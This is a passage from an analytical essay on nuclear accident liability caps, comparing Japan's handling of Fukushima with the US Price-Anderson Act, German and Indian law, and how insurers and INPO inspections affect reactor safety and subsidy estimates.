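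In return for the money, the state took control of TEPCO. The NDF holds more than half of the votes and can raise its share above two-thirds. It places its own staff in the company, and any reorganisation needs its approval in advance.

### Fukushima against the American fund

The usual estimate of the accident's total cost is ¥23.4 trillion, which Guava News' *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Estimated to Cost ¥23.4 Trillion* (2026) takes from a Kyodo News opinion piece. About ¥8 trillion of this is for dismantling the plant, which the American fund would not cover, so it is better to compare the fund with the other ¥15.4 trillion, which is for compensation, decontamination and waste storage.

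| | Yen | Dollars, at ¥159 to the dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Paid by TEPCO's cover | 0.19 trillion | 1.2 billion |
| State-financed grants by late August 2026 | 11.6 trillion | 73 billion |
| Estimated cost beyond the plant | 15.4 trillion | 97 billion |
| Estimated total cost | 23.4 trillion | 147 billion |
| American fund, one incident | | 16.3 billion |
| American fund, three incidents at one site | | 47.8 billion |

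Fukushima's cost beyond the plant, ¥15.4 trillion, is about six times the American fund for one incident. Even if the three reactor meltdowns there counted as separate incidents, the American limit would cover only half of the cost. These comparisons depend heavily on the exchange rate. At ¥100 to the dollar, a typical rate for much of the 2010s, the cost would be $154 billion.

The total could easily rise. TEPCO has spent or can foresee spending about ¥5.4 trillion on dismantling the plant, although NDF and TEPCO note that the items in this figure overlap slightly. They expect preparations for removing the melted fuel on a large scale to take another 12 to 15 years.

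### What a cap would have changed

A cap probably would not have spared the Japanese government much of this expense. TEPCO was one of the largest electric utilities in the world, but it could not have paid ¥15.4 trillion with or without a cap. When damages exceed the few billion dollars that a utility can raise, the state has to pay the rest, at least at first, or victims will not be fully compensated.

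There is little evidence for this, because Fukushima is the only disaster of its size at a privately owned reactor. Chernobyl belonged to the Soviet state, which had to deal with the consequences itself. We can only guess what Congress would do if damages from an accident exceeded the American cap. One hint is that the federal government contributed to the clean-up at Three Mile Island even though no law required it to.

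A cap determines what victims can demand and what the state can ask for in return. In Japan, victims kept a legal claim against TEPCO for all their losses. After an American accident that caused $97 billion of damage, victims would have a legal claim to about 17% of their losses, or about half if a court counted the accident as three incidents, and would depend on Congress for the rest.

An American company with 20 reactors would owe at most about $3.3 billion for one incident, and its shareholders could keep the rest of the company unless Congress passed a special tax. TEPCO's shareholders, by contrast, lost control of the company and most of the value of their shares, and its profits are committed to paying for Fukushima for decades.

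Unlimited liability exposed TEPCO to bankruptcy, in which its bondholders would have had a stronger claim on its assets than the victims. That was one reason for the government to rescue the company, and the rescue also protected investors who had lent to it knowing that its liability was unlimited. The American government would have less reason to rescue an operator, because most of the compensation fund would come from other companies.

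The American Act also sets in advance how much other operators must contribute. Japan had no such arrangement in 2011 and made other utilities pay into the NDF only after the accident, so they had no chance beforehand to price the risk or inspect TEPCO's plants.

### Germany and India

Germany combined unlimited liability with a pool. Its operators had to show that they could pay €2.5 billion for an accident. Insurers provided about a tenth of this, and the companies that owned the plants guaranteed the rest for one another. Unlike American operators, these companies would have contributed only if the company responsible and its parent ran out of money. If damage exceeded €2.5 billion, the responsible operator would have been liable for the excess with all its assets.

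This arrangement made the company that caused the accident pay more of the bill. But €2.5 billion is only about 3% of the estimated cost of the Fukushima disaster outside the plant, so after a disaster of that size the German government would probably have faced the same choice as Japan's. Germany closed its last three power reactors in 2023 without ever using the pool.

India's dispute was about suppliers' liability. Its 2010 law capped what the operator owed at 15 billion rupees, then a little over $300 million, and made the government responsible for a further amount. It also let the operator recover its payments from a supplier whose defective equipment or poor service had caused the accident. Many Indian politicians had in mind the 1984 Bhopal disaster, in which gas from a pesticide plant run by Union Carbide's Indian subsidiary killed thousands of people. Victims thought the company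 paid far too little.

American suppliers were used to protection under the Price-Anderson Act. The New Indian Express' *UPA should not dilute nuclear liability law* (2011), an opinion piece supporting India's nuclear liability law, complained that the United States would not let its companies bear the cost of an accident, and called France and Russia more flexible. No American company had built a reactor under the law by the time India replaced it in December 2025.

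The replacement, the SHANTI Act, opened India's nuclear industry to private companies and removed the operator's automatic right to recover money from suppliers of defective equipment. An operator can still write such a right into its contracts. Removing the automatic right may bring in foreign suppliers, but it leaves more of the cost of an accident caused by a faulty part with the operator and, above the operator's cap, with the Indian government or the victims.

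### The lenders' question

In March 2026 Japan agreed to help finance small reactors in Tennessee and Alabama, a project of about $40 billion. By July the Japanese and American governments were stuck on whether Japanese lenders might have to pay for an accident there, according to the trade magazine *Nuclear Engineering International*'s summary of a *Financial Times* report, which cited four people familiar with the talks. Japan wanted a binding written assurance that the state-owned Japan Bank for International Cooperation and other lenders would owe nothing to victims. American officials said the project's structure already ensured this and that their lawyers had explained why in a written presentation.

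Japan and the United States protect lenders in different ways. Japanese law allows victims to sue only the operator. American law lets them sue others too, but places the cost on the operator. A lender to an American reactor could therefore be sued, although it would be unlikely to pay compensation from its own funds. It might still worry about legal costs that aren't covered, or about punitive damages, on which the Act is unclear.

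Even a small risk of this kind led Japanese negotiators to insist on settling the issue before any money was paid. Gas plants under the same investment agreement went ahead, however. Jiji Press' *JBIC, 2 American Banks to Lend 4.6 B. Dollars for U.S. Projects* reported that in August the Japan Bank for International Cooperation and two American banks agreed to lend $4.61 billion for plants in Pennsylvania and Texas. Liability may not be the only reason for the difference, since small reactors are also a newer technology and riskier to build.

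## Does the cap make operators less careful, and how large a subsidy is it?

In theory, a liability cap gives a reactor operator less reason to prevent a very large accident. The size of this effect depends on what the operator would lose anyway, since such an accident would also destroy its plant and perhaps the company. Nobody has measured the effect on safety. Economists have published two estimates of the subsidy from the cap Congress set in 1988, $21 million and $2.3 million per reactor per year. One of the economists who produced the lower estimate later called both unreliable.

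### How much safety a firm will pay for

The standard model comes from the economist Steven Shavell, who published it in 1986. Let *x* be what a firm spends on safety each year, *p*(*x*) the yearly chance of an accident at that level of spending, and *L* the harm an accident would do to other people. A firm that had to pay for all the harm would choose *x* to minimise

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *L*.

A firm that had to pay for all the harm it caused would keep adding precautions until the last dollar it spent reduced the expected harm by one dollar. That is also the best outcome for society, because the firm's costs would include its neighbours' losses.

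A firm pays no more for an accident than its assets or the legal cap, whichever is lower. So it minimises *x* + *p*(*x*) × *y*, where *x* is its spending on care, *p*(*x*) is the probability of an accident, and *y* is the smallest of the harm, the cap and the firm's assets. Shavell set *y* at the value of the firm. *The Economics of Nuclear Power*, a doctoral dissertation (Horst 2006), used the legal cap instead, but the mathematics is the same. A firm with $10 billion of assets and no cap takes as much care as a much richer firm with a $10 billion cap, and both take too little if an accident could cost $100 billion.

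Suppose a reactor has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that does $100 billion of damage to the public, and a precaution costing $1 million a year would halve that chance. The precaution would reduce the expected damage from $10 million a year to $5 million, so the operator ought to take it. But an operator with $10 billion of assets can lose no more than that, even without a cap. Its own expected loss would fall only from $1 million a year to $500,000, so it declines the precaution because it would save less than it spent.

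Under the Price-Anderson Act the saving is far smaller. The operator at fault owes the same retrospective premium as every other operator, at most $165.9 million per reactor, so halving the chance of an accident saves it about $8,300 a year. That figure is slightly too high because the operator pays in yearly instalments, and Earth Track, a group that campaigns against energy subsidies, points out that the delay makes the premiums worth less than their face value. At 7% interest, seven payments totalling $165.9 million are worth about $138 million on the day of the first one, which reduces the saving to $6,900. A company with 20 reactors would owe 20 premiums, so a precaution at one of them would save it about $166,000 a year before discounting, still well below $1 million.

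The site's insurers would save about $25,000 a year on the first $500 million of damage, but the operator would benefit only if the insurers lowered its premium.

### What the operator loses anyway

Even with the cap, the operator still stands to lose its reactor and the income from it, and to pay any clean-up costs above its property insurance. The $1 million precaution would pay for itself only if the operator stood to lose at least $20 billion in total. The clean-up at Three Mile Island cost $1 billion, far less than that. Dismantling Fukushima Daiichi may cost about $50 billion, which would more than justify the precaution if the operator could pay that much.

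Most companies couldn't, and this limits how much difference the cap makes. Here are three companies that each own a reactor with the same risk. In each case the accident costs the company $6 billion at its own plant, before any claims from the public:

| Company | Loses with the cap | Precaution saves per year | Loses without the cap | Precaution saves per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owns only this plant, worth $6 billion | $6 billion | $300,000 | $6 billion | $300,000 |
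| One reactor, $10 billion of assets | $6.2 billion | $308,000 | $10 billion | $500,000 |
| Twenty reactors, $40 billion of assets | $9.3 billion | $466,000 | $40 billion | $2 million |

The cap changes only the third company's decision. Without it, that company would buy the precaution to protect its other $34 billion in assets. The second company declines either way. The cap is irrelevant to the first because the accident leaves nothing for a court to take. Horst makes the same point about the model, arguing that if all of a firm's assets are in one plant and an accident destroys it, the threat of liability does not deter the firm unless it has other assets or insurance.

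So the cap probably weakens the incentive to be careful most at the largest and richest operators. A company can get much the same protection without the cap by putting each reactor in a separate subsidiary with few other assets, if courts respect the separation.

The cap may also affect an operator's decisions after an accident has begun. Heyes and Liston-Heyes note in *Capping Environmental Liability* (2000) that once damage passes the cap, further damage costs the operator nothing. The pool has a similar effect well below the cap. Between $500 million and $16.3 billion, another $1 billion of harm to the public costs the operator about $10.5 million per reactor, because 95 reactors share it. An operator might, for example, be able to save a $5 billion reactor by waiting an hour before flooding it, at the risk of contaminating a nearby town. The operator would bear the loss of the reactor,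 but others would pay for almost all of the damage to the town.

### Duke Power

A federal judge accepted the moral hazard argument in 1977, and the Supreme Court rejected it a year later.

The case began in 1973, when Duke Power was building two nuclear plants, each about 16 or 17 miles from Charlotte, North Carolina. An environmental group, a labour union and 40 people who lived near the sites asked the court to declare the $560 million cap unconstitutional. They did not seek damages or an order to stop construction.

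Judge McMillan heard four days of evidence and toured one of the plants. In his opinion, printed in Environmental Law Reporter's *Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission* (1977), he praised Duke's staff for their competence and determination but found a real possibility of an accident costing more than $560 million. He reasoned that death or serious injury to between 500 and 1,000 people could exceed that amount, even before property damage. He also found that Duke would not have been building the plants without the Act.

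McMillan held that the cap deprived people of property without due process of law. His main reasons were that the amount victims could recover had no rational relation to what they might lose, that the Act tended "to encourage irresponsibility in matters of safety and environmental protection", and that victims got nothing of value in exchange for the rights they gave up.

He conceded that a meltdown would be "a devastating blow to the treasuries of even the largest power companies". He claimed only that a low cap on what a company owes the public tends to reduce the steps it takes to protect them. In Shavell's model, this is a claim about the last dollar of safety spending, and the model supports it for any company that would still have money after losing its plant.

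In explaining his third reason, McMillan rejected the defendants' comparison of the Act to workers' compensation, in which an injured worker accepts a limited sum but doesn't have to prove that the employer was careless. He replied that a reactor's neighbours would not have to prove carelessness anyway. North Carolina's courts already imposed strict liability for blasting and quarrying, and he expected them to do the same for reactors, so operators gave up almost nothing when they waived their defences. Unlike airline passengers who accept limited compensation when they choose to fly, a plant's neighbours have no choice about the risk. He also doubted that the money would come quickly, since a court would have to approve payments once they passed $84 million, and he thought it was wishful thinking to expect Congress to vote more money after a disaster. He noted that the cap applied even to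 gross negligence.

He also found a violation of equal protection, because the whole country would benefit from nuclear power while people who happened to live downwind would bear the loss. Congress could instead have made all the power companies share the loss, or paid for it from the Treasury.

The Supreme Court reversed the decision in June 1978. Chief Justice Burger wrote for six of the nine justices. The other three agreed with the outcome but thought the courts should not have decided the constitutional question.

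Burger treated the Act as an economic regulation, which courts strike down only if Congress acted arbitrarily and irrationally. Congress therefore needed only a plausible reason for the cap, and its wish to attract private companies was enough. He admitted that any figure for the cap would be somewhat arbitrary. The Court thought an accident above the cap extremely unlikely, and it gave weight to Congress's promise to take further action if one happened.

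On irresponsibility, he argued that the cap did not weaken the detailed safety review every reactor had to pass before it got a licence. He added that the utility itself "would suffer perhaps the largest damages" in an accident, so the risk of bankruptcy was "no small incentive" to be careful.

Nine months later, Three Mile Island supported Burger's second point, at least for an accident of that size, because the clean-up cost about 14 times as much as the public's claims. At Fukushima, by contrast, the estimated cost beyond the plant is nearly twice the cost of dismantling it. Burger's argument is therefore strongest for accidents too small to reach the cap. It also doesn't fully answer McMillan's argument, because a utility can have a large incentive to avoid accidents and still have a smaller one than it would without the cap.

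The summary of the U.S. Supreme Court's ruling in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc.* (1978) describes the $560 million fund, together with Congress's promise, as "a fair and reasonable substitute" for uncertain damages from a company that might soon run out of money. Victims would also avoid the delay of proving fault. In effect, the Court compared the fund with what a bankrupt utility could pay, while McMillan had compared it with what the victims would lose. Both comparisons are reasonable, but they lead to different conclusions whenever the damage exceeds the fund and the fund exceeds what the company could pay.

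The Court left one route open for victims, who could still sue the United States for taking their property without just compensation. It did not decide whether such a claim could succeed, and the question remains unsettled because no American accident has reached the cap.

### Can regulators make up the difference?

Burger's first argument, about licensing, matters more in practice, because an operator with little financial reason to take a precaution will still take it if the NRC requires it and checks compliance.

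The economist Anthony Heyes, writing in the Cato Institute's magazine Regulation (2002), accepted that regulation could substitute for liability but doubted that it would do so completely. Unless the regulator practically runs the plant, the operator will make some choices about safety, and saving money will affect them. Heyes cited testimony from a 1990s lawsuit in which the City of Toronto and others failed to overturn Canada's liability cap. Ralph Winter, an economist at the University of Toronto, told the court that an internal memo showed the utility Ontario Hydro weighing the cost of extra safety measures, and that the utility had discretion over them despite being regulated. Winter was sure that the cap made accidents more likely. Asked by how much, he said that he could not tell whether it was 13% or 35%, and that he didn't believe anyone could.

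The only statistical evidence is indirect. A company that paid for all the harm it did would take more care near a city than in the countryside, because an accident near a city would cost it more. A capped company has no financial reason to take that extra care if the damage would exceed the cap in both places. In a 1989 study, Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell examined how quickly plants took up opportunities to improve safety, and did not find that plants in densely populated areas were quicker. Horst suggests that the Act may give operators too little incentive to be careful, and that regulators may have trouble tailoring their rules to each site.

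I'd expect the same result without a cap if every operator were too small to pay for a major accident, so the study cannot separate the effect of the cap from that of limited assets. The data may also have been too sparse to show a difference.

In Horst's own model, a lower cap can make reactors safer. Suppose a plant earns $8 million a year before safety costs, and its expected liability is $5 million. A regulator that wants the plant to stay open can require only about $3 million of safety spending, or a little more if the spending itself reduces the liability. If a cap cuts the expected liability to almost nothing, the regulator can require nearly $8 million. This works only if the regulator knows how much the plant earns and requires so much safety spending that the plant only breaks even. Horst doubts that real regulators set policy by such a simple calculation.

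### Pricing the protection

A liability cap benefits an operator even if no accident ever happens. In 1992 the economist Benjamin Zycher argued that the cap would not actually subsidize operators until an accident cost more than the limit. Heyes replied that if the government paid for his car insurance, it would be helping him whether or not he crashed.

The usual way to value the cap is to estimate what an operator would pay to insure the damage above it. This requires multiplying the excess damage of each possible accident by its probability, adding up the results, and allowing for the insurer's costs, but nobody knows the probabilities.

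Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, tried to infer the expected damage above the cap from the premium for the first $160 million of cover and the NRC's estimate of the chance of a worst-case accident. They assumed that accident damage followed a log-logistic distribution, in which small accidents are common and enormous ones are rare but possible. They fitted the distribution to both figures and estimated the expected damage above the cap at $60 million per reactor per year under the old $560 million cap and $21 million under the $7 billion cap of 1988.

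Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, a comment that shares its title with the original paper, showed that Dubin and Rothwell had overestimated the subsidy by a factor of between four and ten because they misread the insurance policy. They thought it covered only accidents whose total damage was under $160 million, but it covered the first $160 million of any accident. After a $1 billion accident, for example, the insurers would pay $160 million, but Dubin and Rothwell assumed they would pay nothing. If part of the premium covers large accidents, the same premium implies fewer accidents overall, and therefore a smaller subsidy.

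Heyes and Liston-Heyes refitted the curve so that insurers' expected payments were $280,000 per reactor per year and the chance of an accident costing $10 billion or more was 8 in 10 million. Their estimate of the subsidy fell to $13.3 million per reactor per year under the old cap and $2.3 million under the new one. For a 1,000-megawatt reactor running 90% of the time, $2.3 million a year is about 0.03 cents per kilowatt-hour.

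The same two economists applied the method to Canada, where the law capped liability at C$75 million. They took a reactor at Darlington, Ontario, whose insurance cost C$125,000 a year in 1995, and deducted 30% for the insurer's overheads and profit. Experts disagreed about the worst case, so they tried two probabilities and five sizes of loss:

| Worst-case loss | Subsidy at 1 in 1,000,000 per year | Subsidy at 1 in 100,000 per year |
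|---|---|---|
| C$1 billion | C$0.67 million | C$1.37 million |
| C$10 billion | C$14.7 million | C$16.3 million |
| C$20 billion | C$31.4 million | C$33.4 million |
| C$40 billion | C$64.9 million | C$69.6 million |
| C$100 billion | C$164 million | C$208 million |

The highest estimate of the subsidy is about 300 times the lowest. In most cases the subsidy was under 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, less than a 1992 study's estimate of the environmental harm from coal or gas plants in Ontario.

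A tenfold change in probability makes oddly little difference to the subsidy. A 1 in 100,000 chance of losing C$10 billion is worth C$100,000 a year, yet the table gives a subsidy of C$16.3 million. The premium seems to explain this. After overheads, the insurers expected to pay C$87,500 a year on C$75 million of cover, which implies at most a 1 in 857 yearly chance of an accident that uses up the cover. That chance multiplied by C$10 billion is C$11.7 million, very close to the C$11.5 million of total expected damage that Heyes and Liston-Heyes calculated for this case. Their results therefore look as if nearly every accident that used up the insurance became a worst case, which would make worst cases more than a hundred times as common as the experts assumed.

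### Why the estimates differ so much

In 2002 Heyes rejected both American estimates, including his own, as "at best, unreliable and, at worst, deeply flawed". The method assumes that someone at the insurance company knows the true risk and has set the premium accordingly, and Heyes was confident that nobody did. He did not think his own figure was any closer to the truth than Dubin and Rothwell's.

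Heyes guessed that the subsidy might be anywhere from 0.5 to 30 cents per kilowatt-hour, but I suspect the units are wrong. His article also gives the estimate from his own research as 2 to 3 cents, about a hundred times what $2.3 million a year works out to per kilowatt-hour. Dividing his guess by a hundred as well would give roughly $400,000 to $24 million per reactor per year, which is much closer to the published estimates.

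A simpler calculation for today's $16.3 billion cap shows how much depends on the assumptions. If only one size of accident is possible, the expected damage above the cap per reactor per year is:

| Chance per year | $20 billion accident | $100 billion accident | $400 billion accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $370,000 | $8.4 million | $38 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $3,700 | $84,000 | $380,000 |

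The estimates also depend on what they assume would happen without the Act. Most assume that operators would pay for all the damage they caused. Horst objects that this is unrealistic, since a company can't pay more than it has. He adds that an owner who faced ruinous costs would close the plant. If a plant makes a profit of $15 million a year under the Act and full liability would cost it another $60 million a year, the Act is worth only $15 million a year to the owner, who would close the plant rather than run it at a loss. An operator that faced more liability would also presumably spend more on safety, which would make accidents less likely and so reduce the expected cost of the extra liability.

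Taking bankruptcy into account can make the subsidy disappear. Suppose each of the 94 operating reactors has a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a $100 billion accident. The owner of one reactor would pay an average of $1.56 million a year in retrospective premiums, nearly all of it for accidents at other companies' plants. Without the Act, an owner with $10 billion of assets would lose less, an average of $1 million a year, because bankruptcy would limit its losses to those assets.

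Rothwell eventually reached a similar view. Atomic Insights' *Quantifying the Price-Anderson "subsidy"*, a post on a pro-nuclear blog, quotes his later conclusion that "there has been no direct subsidy of the nuclear power industry" through the Act. That conclusion is about money going to the industry. The public still bears $8.4 million a year of expected damage per reactor in this example, and would bear $9 million if the only source of compensation were a company with $10 billion. Whether people call the cap a large subsidy usually depends on whether they mean the harm that nobody has to pay for or the benefit to the operator.

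The industry insists that it could not do without the Act, and this may be true even if the subsidy is small. Investors may care less about an average cost of a few million dollars a year than about the small chance of losing everything, especially if no insurer will take that risk at any price. Vice President Dick Cheney said that without renewal "nobody's going to invest in nuclear power plants", and an executive at New Brunswick Power said in 1994 that his company would not have built its reactor without the Canadian cap. Heyes instead took the industry's lobbying as a sign that it thought the subsidy was big. He also pointed out that even if Cheney was right, that would not show the plants were worth building.

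### A cap above what the company owns

Some supporters of liability caps argue that a cap can increase deterrence. Trout (2024) makes this argument in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, which draws on nuclear law to propose rules for AI developers. A company's assets already limit what it can pay, so in Trout's view the law can improve on unlimited liability by setting a cap well above those assets and requiring the company to insure up to the cap.

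The argument works only if the insurer can see which precautions an operator takes and adjusts the premium to match. Suppose the law caps liability at $50 billion and requires the operator with $10 billion of assets to insure the whole amount. The $1 million precaution now saves the insurer $2.5 million a year. If the insurer cuts the premium by that much, the operator gains $1.5 million by taking the precaution. If the insurer charges every operator the same premium regardless of precautions, the operator saves nothing by taking it, and has less reason to be careful than if it had no insurance and could lose everything.

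Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, accepts that insurance weakens the policyholder's incentive to be careful, and argues that it reduces harm overall only where the insurer's efforts to prevent losses more than make up for that.

Leaving out the operator's own losses, the possible rules compare like this:

| Rule | Money for victims | Precaution saves the operator, per year |
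|---|---|---|
| Unlimited liability, no insurance | $10 billion | $500,000 |
| $50 billion cap, insured, premium reflects care | $50 billion | $2.5 million |
| $50 billion cap, insured, same premium for all | $50 billion | nothing |
| Price-Anderson retrospective premiums | $15.8 billion | $8,300 |

The Price-Anderson cap is higher than this operator's assets, as the argument requires, and victims would receive more than the operator could have paid alone. But about 97% of the fund comes from retrospective premiums, which are the same for careless and careful operators. So the Act compensates victims better than unlimited liability would, but on these numbers it gives operators much less incentive to be careful.

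Congress could have created the pool without the cap, as Germany did. The German rule made the responsible company pay first, so under it the precaution would save the operator the full $500,000 a year, and victims could still draw on the pool. The extra compensation comes from requiring companies to have funds ready. A cap helps with that mainly by making the obligation small enough for insurers and other operators to accept.

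## Do shared premiums and insurers' inspections make operators safer?

Inspections by insurers and by other utilities have probably made American reactors safer, but the premiums that depend on them are too small to have improved safety alone. A single-reactor plant spends about as much on a year of liability insurance as it earns in a day. An operator has far more to fear from a long shutdown, which the NRC can order. The private inspectors' effect is hard to measure because every large American reactor has the same ones, so researchers have no uninspected plants for comparison.

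### Who inspects a reactor

Besides the NRC, three private organisations check how American companies run their reactors.

American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), the pool that sells the primary layer of liability cover, employs nuclear engineers. According to ANI's *Engineering for Safety*, they assess plants for underwriting and rating, recommend ways to make losses rarer and smaller, and help investigate claims. They do this to protect the money of the pool's insurers and of the reinsurers that insure them. Forbes (1980), an ANI employee, wrote that the inspections concentrated on a plant's programs and management, to complement the government's inspections. For example, an ANI engineer might look at how a plant trains and supervises the people who measure workers' radiation doses.

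Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) covers damage to the plants themselves. It is a mutual, owned by the companies it insures, so if a fire wrecks one member's turbine, a fund that belongs to all of them pays for it. The rating agency's announcement *A.M. Best Affirms NEIL's Financial Strength and Issuer Credit Ratings* credits NEIL with enough money to cover two full-limit losses, but warns that it depends on a single industry. American Nuclear Insurers, a liability insurer, runs a pool that reinsures NEIL's property cover, so a ruined reactor could cost that pool money even if no radiation escaped.

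The nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, a few months after the Three Mile Island accident, to inspect one another's plants. INPO does not sell insurance. Its inspection teams, which include staff on loan from other utilities, grade each plant, recommend improvements and pass on good practices. INPO normally keeps the grades private.

INPO can't fine anyone or close a plant, but an operator would find it very hard to leave. NEIL insures only INPO members and is currently the only company that sells the on-site insurance the NRC requires. An operator that quit INPO would therefore lose its property cover and, unless it found another insurer, break the NRC's rules. Trout adds that NEIL uses INPO's inspections in deciding whom to insure and what to charge.

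ANI has similar leverage because no other pool sells the primary layer. But refusing to insure a plant is too drastic to threaten over every weak training course, so ANI has to rely on persuasion and price for ordinary problems.

### What goes into a premium

According to the NRC, the average liability premium in 2025 was about $1.5 million per site, compared with $1.1 million for a site with one reactor. A second or third reactor costs less to insure because it shares the first one's cover. The country has about 54 sites, so ANI collects roughly $80 million a year.

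ANI adjusts the premium for how well a company runs its plant. After an inspection, the engineers give the site an Engineering Rating Factor, which can add a surcharge to the base premium. If a poor rating added 20%, for example, a site with one reactor would pay about $220,000 more a year.

Under what ANI calls the Industry Credit Rating Plan, the insurers also put part of each premium into a reserve and, after about ten years, refund to operators whatever has not been spent on claims. The refund depends on the whole industry's claims, so it does little to reward a careful operator. Suppose 54 sites have paid equally into the reserve and one careless site causes a $27 million claim. That site loses $500,000 of its refund, and the other 53 lose the remaining $26.5 million.

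### A year's premium and a day's electricity

A 1,000-megawatt reactor at full power produces 24,000 megawatt-hours a day. At $40 per megawatt-hour, that earns $960,000, so the average single-reactor premium is worth about 27 hours of output. The operator has much larger sums at risk:

| What the operator could lose | Rough amount | Does its own care reduce the risk? |
|---|---|---|
| A 20% surcharge on its liability premium | $220,000 a year | Yes |
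| Retrospective premiums for one accident | up to $165.9 million per reactor | Only for accidents at its own plant |
| Sales during a two-year shutdown | $630 million | Yes |
| The reactor itself | several billion dollars | Yes |

The liability premium gives operators only a weak incentive to spend on safety. An operator might spend $1 million a year to halve a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $100 billion accident. Even if ANI then waived the whole $1.1 million premium, the operator would gain only $100,000. ANI would have no reason to waive that much, because its own expected claims would fall by only about $25,000.

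The risk of a shutdown gives an operator a stronger reason to be careful than the retrospective premium does. A shutdown costs more than the largest premium, the NRC can order one without waiting for an accident, and it is far more likely than a meltdown. If bad management brings a 1 in 50 chance each year of losing two years' sales, the expected loss is $12.6 million a year, and halving that chance would easily pay for the $1 million precaution.

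### Why the utilities began to inspect one another

Operators owe retrospective premiums for accidents at other companies' reactors, so they have a financial interest in how those companies behave. Reddy argues in a blog post on insurance and AI that this interest encouraged utilities to monitor one another and was part of the reason they created INPO.

The dates don't fit well with the claim that shared premiums led utilities to create the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Congress introduced retrospective premiums in 1975, but the utilities created nothing like INPO until four years later, after the accident at Three Mile Island, which never came close to triggering those premiums.

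The shared premiums were also small, at most $5 million per reactor for one accident. If each of the 67 reactors in the scheme in 1979 had a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an accident that used up the fund, halving that chance at every reactor would have saved owners, on average, about $17,000 a year per reactor. Today the same improvement would save about $790,000 a year per reactor. Shared premiums may therefore help explain why utilities keep paying for INPO, but probably not why they founded it.

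Shared premiums also improve safety only through a joint body. Making one competitor's reactor half as dangerous would save an operator about $8,300 a year for each reactor it owned, too little to pay for even one good inspector. Every utility would prefer the others to pay for the inspections. NEIL's membership rule largely solves this problem, because a utility that stops contributing to INPO loses its insurance.

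Joseph Rees gives a better explanation of INPO's origins in *Hostages of Each Other* (1996). After Three Mile Island, utilities realised that one company's accident could turn the public and the government against all of them. Regulators tightened the rules for every plant, not just the one that had failed. Trout makes the same argument and observes that the utilities organised themselves only after a disaster.

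But a shared reputation also gives companies a reason to hide bad news. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, the case began to expose the plant's poor practices and the manufacturer's weak quality control. According to Trout, other nuclear utilities pressed for the settlement to stop more of this from coming out. The evidence they wanted to keep quiet might have helped other operators avoid the same mistakes.

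### Peach Bottom

INPO's best-known success was at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania run by the Philadelphia Electric Company. INPO had repeatedly warned the company's managers about the plant, but they had not done enough. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room.

INPO then shared its unheeded warnings with the company's board and the NRC, something it almost never does. By the spring of 1988, the chief executive and the chief operating officer were leaving. The plant stayed shut for about two years.

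The dismissals, which Trout, drawing on Rees, cites as evidence of INPO's power, are at least as good evidence of the NRC's. Private warnings had failed for years, and the executives left only after the government had closed their plant. INPO did contribute by telling the board that the trouble went well beyond a few operators sleeping on duty and that management had been warned. Without INPO, the NRC could still have punished the company, but it might not have known whom to blame.

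Rees and Neil Gunningham similarly argued that self-regulation across the industry depends on a constant threat of stricter government rules.

### Can insurers tell which plants are safer?

Insurers can make operators safer through prices only if they can tell safer plants from riskier ones. In *Insurance as a Private Sector Regulator and Promoter of Security and Safety*, Gudgel (2022) compared the role of insurance in nuclear power, environmental pollution and hospital cybersecurity, and concluded that insurance "can improve" safety. For nuclear power, he found that ANI's rating factor rose and fell with the NRC's reports and INPO's private safety index. In *Insurance and the public–private management of risk*, Gudgel (2023) extended the comparison to property premiums.

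The agreement among the three sets of ratings is decent evidence that ANI's ratings measure something real, but weaker evidence that they make plants safer. The ratings may also overlap because the inspectors talk to one another. ANI describes its inspections as independent, but says it keeps in touch with the NRC and INPO to avoid duplicating work. A stronger test of the ratings' effect on safety would be whether plants improved more after a surcharge than similar plants that had avoided one.

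Trout, who works for a company that insures AI systems, also argues that the insurers estimated accident risk better than the government did. He cites *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool* (Chernick, Fairley and colleagues, 1981), which calculated from premiums that insurers were in effect assuming one serious accident in every 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). The government's main safety study, published in 1975, had estimated one in every 20,000. Trout reads the NRC's 1992 analysis of actual events at reactors as showing that the insurers' figure was closer.

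The premium implied one serious accident every 400 reactor-years, which may have been closer to the true rate in the 1970s but has not been since. At that rate, about 11 cores would have melted in the roughly 4,500 reactor-years that American reactors have run since 1981, but none has. Either reactors became much safer or the premium was never really a forecast of meltdowns.

There is some reason to suspect the second, because premiums also pay for overheads, profit and smaller claims. Forbes wrote in 1980 that claims over workers' routine exposure to radiation were becoming a more realistic source of losses for the pool. The insurers also eventually refund part of what they charge, which further complicates the calculation.

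Trout reports that insurers have been keeping more of the risk and passing less to reinsurers, which suggests growing confidence. But their $500 million limit is lower, after inflation, than the $60 million they offered in 1957, which would be worth nearly $700 million today.

### What has improved since 1979

American reactors run far more reliably than they did at the time of Three Mile Island. According to the U.S. Energy Information Administration, they produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980, 66% in 1990 and 88% in 2000, and have since stayed at around 90% or above. They also shut down automatically less often. An automatic shutdown is a safety measure, but it usually means that something else has gone wrong. According to the industry's own figures, a typical reactor had about seven in 1980 and less than one a year by 2000.

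Accident precursors, events that make damage to a reactor core more likely, have also become rarer. Arceneaux and colleagues, the contractors who wrote the NRC's 2021 report to Congress, reported that the agency's count of these events fell over ten years, except in two categories that stayed flat. They called the state of safety "high and improving", and the NRC, in its own evaluation, took the falling trends as proof that its oversight worked.

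INPO's supporters could cite the same trends as proof that peer inspection worked. After Three Mile Island, the NRC demanded better training and better control rooms around the time the utilities founded INPO and NEIL, so researchers can't separate the effects of these changes using national figures.

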